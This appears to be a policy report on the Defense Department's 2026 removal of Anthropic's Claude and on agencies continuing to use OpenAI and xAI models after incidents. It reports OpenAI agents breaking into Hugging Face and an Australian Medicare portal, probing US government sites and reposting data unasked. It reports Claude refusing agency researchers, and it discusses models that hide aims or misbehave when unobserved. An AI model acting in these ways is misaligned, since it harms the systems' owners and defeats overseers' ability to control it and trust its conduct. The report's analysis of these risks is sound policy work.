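In June 2024 Anthropic said it was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. It spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other American AI companies received contracts of the same size that month, so the Pentagon already had relationships with possible replacements.

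Claude's most important military use was in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and other data, which the software company Palantir runs. According to a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, analysts use Maven to find satellite images and drone footage, and the system passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used it to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

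To replace Claude in Maven, Palantir would have to choose another model and rebuild parts of the software, a source told Reuters for a March report that Military Times carried. Maven included many prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Elsewhere in the department, developers had made agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, to search large amounts of data. They expected to lose those agents when they changed models.

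Michael told CNBC in March that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop". He was right that most of the work of removing Claude lay in what staff had built around it, though an agency that deleted Outlook would also have to move its email somewhere.

Some of the work of changing models was already routine. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the department, so the department has to install a complete replacement to use a newer Claude. The department and its cloud providers first test the new model with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. The department would have had to do much of this testing for a new version of Claude too. Changing vendors added the work of rebuilding the prompts, workflows and agents, and of getting the altered systems approved again.

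Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, had helped the military adopt chatbots. He estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months under the normal process, but the department had six months.

### From the order to the last user

| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban, with six months for the department to comply |
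| 28 February | 1 | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| 5 March | 6 | The department's chief information officer gives its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| 26 March | 27 | A California court temporarily blocks the ban |
| 1 May | 63 | By this date, eight other companies have agreed to supply AI for classified systems |
| 27 August | 181 | The original six months run out |
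| 10 September | 195 | Michael says "about 90%" of the work has moved |
| 30 September | 215 | A later deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic |
| 5 October | 220 | The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Civilian agencies moved much faster than the military. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the order, and GSA withdrew Anthropic's models from a service it offers to other agencies. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services had already announced that it would disable Claude when it told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". These agencies were probably faster because fewer of their systems relied on the model. The removals may not have been permanent, because the court's decision in late March left the agencies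 free to restore access.

In March, Reuters found considerable resistance inside the Defense Department. An IT contractor said career staff thought the order was "stupid" because they had only just persuaded military users to feel comfortable with AI. Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. A chief information officer at one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others complied, and one official explained that "no one wants to end their career over this".

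Delay was a reasonable risk for an office that expected the government to settle with Anthropic. If the office moved quickly and a settlement followed, it would have paid for a migration it might want to reverse. A settlement was also more likely than the public statements suggested. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Contractors had to choose between committing to a competitor and removing Claude in a way that made it easy to restore.

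The California court's injunction of 26 March may also have contributed to the delay. It covered the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation on which the department had based its removal instructions. The department could still choose to change vendors, and a second designation under another law remained in force, but the original deadline had little legal weight for most of the six months. The BBC could not establish why the department missed the deadline.

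On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved off Anthropic and that all of Palantir's work on Maven had done so "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. It is unclear whether the 90% refers to systems, users or tasks. If the remaining tenth included the most difficult systems, it could have represented much more than a tenth of the work.

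The BBC's sources, however, said the department was still using Claude in the week before 5 October for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran. Several also said that staff used Claude through Maven. The BBC did not say when staff last used Claude through Maven, so both accounts could be partly true. For example, Palantir might have moved Maven's main functions off Claude months earlier while some users kept an older connection to it.

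If the accounts conflict, neither is clearly more reliable. Michael was in charge of AI policy and spoke on the record, but he had promised a quick removal and had reason to report one. The BBC spoke to several people who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI, but they included former officials and contractors, who may not have known about the latest changes. The department's statement gives these sources some support, because the department was answering the BBC's question about continued use and did not say it had stopped long before.

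Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former defence official, thought the delay showed that these models "are not just plug and play".

### How complete was the removal?

A spokesperson told MeriTalk, without qualification, that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The spokesperson did not say when the last office stopped, so the removal may have taken slightly less than 220 days.

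Michael's later comments leave some doubt about whether the Pentagon had stopped using Claude entirely. On 20 November, CNBC asked him whether it was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do. That answer did not rule out other uses, though he may have been speaking loosely.

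While the Defense Department was removing one Anthropic model, at least part of it was apparently adopting another, Mythos, which is especially good at finding flaws in software. The California court cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Mythos. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees used it throughout the dispute. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with.

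The ban on contractors was also narrower than Hegseth had announced. He said on 27 February that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later told the California court that defence contractors could use Claude in work for other customers. They added that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The department could forbid that separately. On this reading, code that Claude had already written could presumably stay in military systems too.

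### What staff lost and gained

The department replaced Claude with several models. It signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, two of which had safety incidents of their own. Two people familiar with the department's use of AI told the BBC that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months.

In March, staff mostly talked about what they were losing. Some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a job Claude had been doing. Programmers missed Claude Code, although one senior official thought they shouldn't have relied on a single tool. A contractor called Claude "the best" and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

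Michael said in September that the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. His account and the contractor's complaint are six months apart, and companies released new models in between, so users may have changed their minds for good reason. But Michael was describing other people's opinions of a policy he had defended, and he gave no test results.

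An official who spoke to DefenseScoop the same week was less satisfied. The official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the gap on GenAI.mil's limits, which kept users from building agents or connecting the models to their email, so a government version of Claude with the same limits might have been just as slow.

The clearest gain was that the department no longer depended on one company. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, because another company's model might overtake it within weeks. Having several vendors also makes the next removal easier, unless developers again tailor each workflow to one company's model instead of building it so that the model can be changed.

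### The war with Iran

The fighting began one day after the order, which was a bad time to replace a tool that analysts used to sort intelligence and identify potential targets. An error in Maven could lead someone to attack the wrong place or miss a threat, whereas an error during an ordinary office migration might lose some email. The war raised the expected harm from mistakes during a change of vendor and gave commanders a good reason to keep a working system until they had tested its replacement.

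Nobody has published an estimate of that cost or shown how much of the delay was due to the war. The strongest evidence is that the department kept using Claude in operations against Iran for about seven months, according to people familiar with the matter, even though it had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. It could have disconnected the model at once, as agencies did with Orion, but evidently considered that worse than keeping it.

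Although the war made Claude harder for the department to give up, it also helped the government defend the ban in court. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court later accepted the approaching war as a reason for the department to act before Anthropic could respond, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

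### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the first designation and the wider ban were unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. The law behind that designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she concluded that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also said the department was free to choose another AI vendor.

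On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court relied on the 2018 supply-chain law, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person" and, in the majority's view, does not require malice. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude's built-in restrictions were a security risk. It also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

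The department needed only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its systems and contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them in writing to do so.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

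Even if Anthropic wins, the department will not have to buy Claude again. Michael said in October that the company's return was not up for discussion. By then, Trump had met Amodei twice at the White House and called him "great", so the politics could change before the contracts do. The department has dropped Claude from its military work, but it is uncertain whether the removal is permanent.

### How hard was it?

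Seven months is fast for a large government migration, and considerably shorter than Saunders's estimate for certification alone. But the department has said only that it stopped using Claude, not that every replacement system had passed certification or that staff could do everything they had done before. An office could comply with the order by going back to Excel instead of replacing the model.

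The department also had advantages that other agencies might lack. The president and the defense secretary had both publicly ordered the removal, and staff feared that resisting would hurt their careers. Several companies selling competing models were willing to accept the department's terms. Claude had been on classified networks for less than two years, whereas agencies have built their work around Microsoft's products for decades. Even so, the department missed its first deadline by more than five weeks.

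An agency whose managers merely preferred a different model could have put off the move much more easily, and would also have had to find funding for it. The department hasn't published what it spent on the migration, how many hours staff lost or whether the change caused operational errors, so the case is a better guide to how long a removal takes than to its expense or disruption.

The delay did limited harm because the dispute was over contract terms and the department was satisfied with Claude's performance. If the model itself had been dangerous, analysts would have been relying on it in a war for most of those seven months.

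## What did agencies do when AI models misbehaved?

While the Defense Department was removing Claude, it was preparing to give its staff access to models from OpenAI and xAI, two companies with recent safety incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. xAI's model, Grok, had produced antisemitic posts in 2025 and sexualized images of real people in early 2026. No US agency appears to have announced that it paused, restricted or cancelled its use of either company's models because of these incidents.

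| Date | Incident or disclosure | Government decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok publishes antisemitic posts | The Defense Department awards xAI a contract worth up to $200 million |
| August and September 2025 | | GSA announces ChatGPT for $1 and Grok for 42 cents |
| December 2025 | | The Defense Department launches GenAI.mil and plans to add ChatGPT and Grok |
| Early 2026 | Grok produces sexualized images of real people | |
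| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| By 4 August 2026 | | Agencies can use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models |
| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI publishes its report on the attack | |
| 31 August 2026 | | The Defense Department adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil |
| 10 September 2026 | OpenAI tells an Australian agency about an intrusion in June | GSA announces a new 27-month agreement with OpenAI |
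| 25 September 2026 | OpenAI discloses unexpected activity on US government websites | |
| 10 November 2026 | | Australia accepts 18 recommendations on AI incidents |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in July 2026 when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two of OpenAI's most capable models were responsible, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the attack was still the most severe event the company had seen.

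Within weeks of the attack, government staff could use one of the AI models that had taken part in it. Kelley (2026) reported on 4 August in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI had opened its GPT-5.6 models, including the one involved in the attack, to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for large organisations.

A developer can run the same model with different instructions, tools and safeguards, which all affect its behavior, so the system an agency got would not necessarily behave as the agents had. But an agency that wanted to rely on those differences needed to know what they were and whether they would have prevented the attack.

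ChatGPT Enterprise already had FedRAMP's approval, and OpenAI seems to have added the new models to the approved service. If so, the process did not require agencies to reconsider. An official could still have told staff not to use GPT-5.6 until OpenAI had explained the attack.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation the same day and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Defense Department therefore had two detailed accounts when it launched ChatGPT on GenAI.mil five days later.

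### ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. MeriTalk reported that more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used it by the end of August 2026. The department then added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, versions made for military staff.

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department had been planning the launch since at least December. The launch therefore suggests that the attack on Hugging Face did not interrupt an existing plan. It is weaker evidence that officials considered the attack and decided it didn't matter. They may have reviewed it privately, but those Vincent quotes talked about speed (one said the department was "moving at wartime speed") and about avoiding dependence on one vendor.

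Both products had clearance at Impact Level 5, which lets them handle sensitive unclassified information. This clearance covers how a cloud service stores and protects data, so it can give an agency confidence that outsiders won't read its documents. It is not designed to test whether a model will exceed its instructions.

The products' limited uses gave the department some protection. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes routine work in human resources, logistics and contracting, and says ChatGPT Mil keeps the department's data inside its own environment. A model that summarises a document for a person has far fewer chances to do harm than an agent working alone on the internet. That protection could weaken because the department plans to add more features. It is also unclear which of OpenAI's models ChatGPT Mil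 used at launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was one of the two behind the attack.

### Grok's two scandals

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler. The Defense Department awarded xAI a contract the same month. That September, GSA announced that any federal agency could use Grok for 42 cents, and quoted an xAI founder who promised a dedicated engineering team to help agencies adopt it.

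Early in 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualized images. The department nonetheless kept Grok in its plans for GenAI.mil and launched it there about eight months later. In its announcement, as quoted by MeriTalk, the department praised the addition of "another top-tier generative AI tool" and the end of "vendor lock".

Eight months was long enough for xAI to change the model and for the department to test it, so Grok's arrival doesn't prove that officials ignored the images. Both scandals involved Grok's public version, and a buyer can check fairly easily whether a military version produces similar material. The July 2025 contract is harder to defend because xAI had much less time to find and fix the cause.

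### OpenAI's agents on US government websites

On Friday 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with government websites in unexpected ways. ABC News reported that the agents had accessed Census Bureau data and public information on two SEC websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents then posted the SEC information elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

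Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, said the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

| Agency | Its public statement |
|---|---|
| SEC | "No nonpublic information was accessed" |
| Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau | The Census information was already public |
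| Education Department | It found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases" |

SlashGear's *ChatGPT Goes Rogue* reports that the Commerce Department gave its statement to The New York Times. The three statements suggest that the direct harm was very small. They are less useful for judging how the AI agents would behave with access to something valuable, because an agent can ignore its instructions and still obtain only public data.

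Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice Department and at state government websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but it could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

The disclosures came six days before GSA's new agreement with OpenAI was due to begin. GSA could have delayed the start while agencies checked their systems, but there is no sign that it did. The September announcement said only that the agreement would include GSA's AI terms "to help safeguard government data". Data protection terms might not cover an agent that reposts public information or tries to enter another agency's website.

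### Australia's response

A more serious incident happened in Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent reached both public and non-public files, which OpenAI said included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

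Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament in November to show how slowly news of the intrusion reached the government. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August, but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff took almost 36 hours to notice. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

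Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September but did not raise the matter, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that the company should have informed those affected much earlier.

The delay matters for American purchases too. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion at least 19 days before ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil. It emailed Services Australia on 9 September, Washington time, and GSA announced its new agreement the next day. OpenAI may have warned US officials privately. If it didn't, they made decisions about its products without knowing that one of its agents had broken into an ally's government website.

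The Australian government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable", and Marles called its impact "relatively minor".

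Marles also said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal". The documents released in November cast doubt on that. Information Age's timeline says the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those websites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, before it turned to the Medicare portal.

OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

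On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government will create a regulator with the power to evaluate AI models and impose large penalties. It will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the offence would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

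Some of these commitments are looser than the headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that under the recommendation on incident reporting, the government need only "consider" making it mandatory. Albanese went further, saying national standards due by the end of the year would require companies to report incidents. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

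OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty. The Australian Federal Police said it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics writes that the agent broke no existing law.

It is unclear whether Australian agencies kept using OpenAI's products. The government does not appear to have announced a ban, but it hasn't said how many agencies used the products. Marles's comments suggest that the government wanted to keep working with AI companies. He said AI was "not a technology we can run away from" and that Australia had to engage with the companies to influence it. Australia went much further than the United States in planning new rules, but there is no evidence that it did more to stop using OpenAI.

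### From one dollar to paying by use

Low prices had already given many US officials access to these models before the incidents of 2026. ChatGPT Enterprise used to cost federal agencies $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 at that price, and $1 in total under the deal that GSA (2025) announced that August.

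FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under GSA's discounted AI deals, giving about 3.4 million employees access to at least one product. GSA later raised its estimate to about 3.5 million, which covers access to AI tools under all its agreements, although NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* says that 3.5 million federal employees used ChatGPT. OpenAI counts just over one million government employees with access to ChatGPT, including some in state and local government.

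The $1 deal expired on 30 September 2026. Under its replacement, agencies pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, at half OpenAI's standard price. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says the company also waives its usual monthly fee of $15 per user. The agreement runs until the end of 2028 and covers GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.6. It also extends to state, local and tribal governments, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT*.

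Nearly every agency that uses ChatGPT will pay more than it did under the $1 deal, but not necessarily more than it did for the old subscription. At half price, an agency would spend $191 a year on an employee whose usage would have cost $382 a year, or about $32 a month, at standard rates. It would spend less on someone who occasionally summarises a document, and could spend far more on someone who runs agents all day.

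GSA has not published what agencies have spent since the change. According to ProPublica, it warns them that costs "can grow quickly" without monitoring and advises them to set usage limits. Grok's price lasts until March 2027, so its renewal cost is unknown. Anthropic's new federal offer, announced on 27 October, is similar to OpenAI's but has a smaller discount, 40 percent (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

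OpenAI's new terms set no minimum order or spending commitment, so an agency that stops using ChatGPT owes nothing more. But it would still have to replace any work it had built around the model.

Higher prices may reduce federal use of AI more than the safety incidents do. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, predicted a "significant slowdown" over the following eight to ten months as introductory discounts ended. He said some agencies were starting to limit employees' daily token use.

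### Was it reasonable to carry on?

The best reason to keep using the models is that none of OpenAI's known incidents happened in a government deployment. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test. Altman said the company's wider review concerned agents that used the internet "during training and evaluation". The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. An agency drafting documents with ChatGPT was using a different product in a much more restricted setting.

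OpenAI also found many of the problems itself. Hours after the September disclosure, it paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months, Condon reported. It said it would resume only when confident it had added enough safeguards. Days later it postponed the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to Știrile ProTV. Agencies could reasonably prefer a vendor that looks for incidents and discloses them to one that reports none because it doesn't look.

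The SlashGear article is more sceptical and argues that stories about rogue AI can benefit OpenAI by making its technology seem impressive. It treats the activity on US government websites as a nuisance rather than an attack. That description fits the agents that copied public data, but not the intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare.

Critics of the government's approach can reasonably reply that developers test models partly to learn what they might do after release, so an incident in testing is evidence about the product. Safeguards in the public version may prevent the same behaviour, but agencies rely mostly on the developer's assurance that they do, and FedRAMP's reduced staff have little time to check it.

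OpenAI's pauses gave agencies limited protection because the company only stopped training unreleased models, and agencies kept using the released ones. President Trump showed no interest in a wider slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

Relying on OpenAI to report incidents also has limits. The company took nearly two months to record the Medicare intrusion and almost another month to report it. Services Australia had not noticed the break-in, and Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. An agency that reports no intrusion may have missed one, as was also the case after the SolarWinds attack. US agencies had some warning, because former officials said in August that AI agents might break into government systems without anyone intending it, according to *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*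 (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Agencies had milder options than dropping OpenAI. They could have kept ChatGPT for office work but barred it from acting on its own, or made the new discount agreement conditional on OpenAI reporting incidents within a few days. The Defense Department's early limits on GenAI.mil had some of the same effect, but there is no evidence that the department introduced them because of the incidents.

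The government has shown it will make agencies remove an AI product quickly. On 26 July 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the secretary of homeland security banned products from the Chinese company DeepSeek across most of the federal government. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* reports that agencies had to remove them immediately and had 60 days to request exceptions. The order cited the Chinese government's power to obtain data from DeepSeek's servers and possible security flaws in its software. It did not allege that DeepSeek's models had broken into anyone's systems.

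## Would agencies drop an AI model whose safety is in doubt?

Agencies kept SolarWinds, Microsoft and CrowdStrike after serious failures, which suggests that they would also keep an AI model whose safety was in doubt. The argument has four steps:

1. Agencies mostly stayed with all three vendors after proven failures.
2. They stayed largely because leaving was expensive and the alternatives weren't clearly safer, and both reasons apply to frontier AI models.
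3. Doubt about a product gives officials weaker grounds for acting than a proven failure does.
4. Agencies would therefore probably keep a model they had reason to doubt.

The most serious concern an agency could have about a model is that it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer and user did not intend. The conclusion is probably right for most agencies, but the argument for it is weaker than it looks.

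### The vendors that agencies did drop

The SolarWinds, Microsoft and CrowdStrike failures became famous because so many organisations used the products. Wide use also makes a product hard to leave, so a list of famous failures will include many vendors that survived. If a small company lost its few federal customers after a breach, hardly anyone would notice. The three cases therefore can't show how often agencies leave a vendor that fails them. They are better evidence about large American suppliers whose products are already widely used, and a leading AI company may soon be one of those.

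The federal government has ordered agencies to remove products from at least four vendors: Kaspersky, Acronis, DeepSeek and Anthropic. The first three are foreign. Officials treated Kaspersky, a Russian company, very differently from Microsoft, although both sold software with deep access to government computers.

The DeepSeek order shows how little proof officials need when the vendor is Chinese. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to 26 June 2026, not 26 July, and notes that some of the homeland security secretary's concerns, such as staff giving away sensitive data in their prompts, could apply to American models too. DeepSeek differed in that Chinese law could force the company to hand that data over. Agencies seeking an exception must give a "compelling justification", such as being unable to carry out a critical task.

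Officials have also briefly backed away from an American model because of its behaviour. In 2025 GSA was apparently about to offer agencies xAI's Grok on terms similar to its deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. The plan fell through after Grok began producing antisemitic posts, according to FedScoop, citing a Wired report based on unnamed sources. GSA announced a 42-cent deal for Grok that September.

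*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, raised concerns about Grok's antisemitic posts, its misinformation and xAI's access to sensitive government data. The Defense Department still went on to give Grok to its staff.

If Wired's sources were right, GSA could drop Grok easily because few agencies had built anything on it. Much therefore depends on when doubts about a model arise. An agency that learns of them before signing a contract can choose another model, but two years later it may have hundreds of tasks to move to a replacement.

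### Easier to replace than email

Agencies can often replace an AI model more easily than an email system. Replacing an email system means moving years of old messages, whereas a model usually works on documents that the agency keeps elsewhere. Competing models also connect to other software in similar ways, taking in text and sending text back, so a developer can sometimes switch a simple tool to another company's model by changing a few lines of code.

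The Defense Department now has alternatives. Emil Michael told reporters that the models it uses "each have different attributes depending on the mission", according to Vincent. ChatGPT and Grok have the same clearance for sensitive unclassified work that Claude received in June 2025, so an office could move some tasks among the three without a new security review.

Agents make switching models harder. They depend on prompts, tools and permissions that developers have adjusted for one model, and another model may respond differently to the same instructions. The department took 220 days to remove Claude, which gives some idea of the work involved. Agencies are likely to have more agents in future. In July 2026 a military task force was already teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them.

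Staff can also come to depend on AI in general. One official told Vincent that employees must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. A rule like that doesn't tie the office to OpenAI or Google, but it would make it hard to stop using AI altogether.

Rival models may have the same fault. Companies train their models in broadly similar ways, and the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that several other AI companies have disclosed incidents of their models going rogue. The government's concession that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models also suggests that the risk is shared. If the next vendor's model is equally likely to cause serious harm, an agency would be no safer after switching, however little the move cost. It would have to restrict its use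 of all such models or accept the risk.

### No file to delete

After the three earlier failures, each vendor could remove a specific cause: Orion's tampered file, Microsoft's stolen key and CrowdStrike's faulty update. Agencies therefore had reason to think the immediate problem was over.

A developer can't do the same for a misaligned model. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers that together determine how the model responds, so an engineer couldn't find an unwanted aim in one place and delete it. The developer would have to supply a newly trained model, as Anthropic does when it replaces Claude, and the agency would need new evidence that the replacement behaved better.

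Testing can supply only some of that evidence. The Defense Department routinely compares a new model's answers with earlier ones, which is a sensible way to detect a loss of accuracy. The comparison is much less useful against a model that misbehaves only in rare situations, or only when it detects signs that nobody is checking. No accepted test would show an official whether a developer had removed a hidden aim or taught the model to conceal it.

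The department has been inconsistent about this. Michael warned in his memo that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to explain why the department's own testing would miss them. If the department trusts its tests enough to approve ChatGPT and Grok, it should have given them some weight when judging Claude. Tests that can't find hidden biases would leave it with the same problem in every model it bought instead.

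Developers sometimes act on the results of their own tests. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision is reassuring about OpenAI's willingness to hold a model back, but less so about the models it has released, because a model can pass a test that was not designed to catch its fault.

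### When the vendor is not the victim

Spies attacked SolarWinds and Microsoft, so officials could blame Russia and China as well as the vendors. During the clean-up, the vendors and agencies both wanted the intruders out. If an AI model were misaligned, the product itself would be causing the harm, so officials would have no foreign intruder to blame.

This might make officials act faster, but the CrowdStrike outage gives some reason to doubt it. Most of CrowdStrike's customers appear to have stayed even though its own product caused the damage. Agencies also kept Microsoft even though it couldn't explain how its key was stolen. A misaligned model would probably be a harder case than either, because the fault would be in the vendor's own product and the vendor couldn't explain it.

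Officials may also be hard to convince that anything is wrong. A weak security check looks the same in the code whether the model wrote it deliberately or by mistake. To tell which it was, investigators would need many examples or a record of the model's reasoning, and they might still disagree about what the record meant.

Agencies have so far judged AI incidents mainly by the damage. OpenAI's agents found developer keys, which let programs request government data, on an Education Department website. OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies involved, but the department's public statement covered only the effect on its own systems, which is what a security team asks about after a break-in. The statement did not address why the agents had gone beyond their instructions or whether they would do it again with access to something more valuable.

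### Doubt can be enough

The argument's least convincing claim is that doubt is a weaker reason to act than proven failure. The government ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky, DeepSeek and Anthropic products mainly because of what officials thought might happen, but it never ordered a permanent removal after the three proven failures.

Supply-chain law encourages agencies to drop a model whose safety is in doubt. It is meant to keep out products that might cause harm, so an official doesn't have to wait for an attack. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic, the official doesn't have to show bad intent either. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority said the law was concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", and read "manipulate" to mean simply arranging, operating or controlling something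 skilfully.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that satisfied the court. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and the government said Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable.

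An official worried about misalignment could use much of this reasoning. Bloomberg Government reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and a government lawyer warned that it might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of". The lawyer meant limits that Anthropic might have added on purpose, but an agency would have the same difficulty finding an unintended aim.

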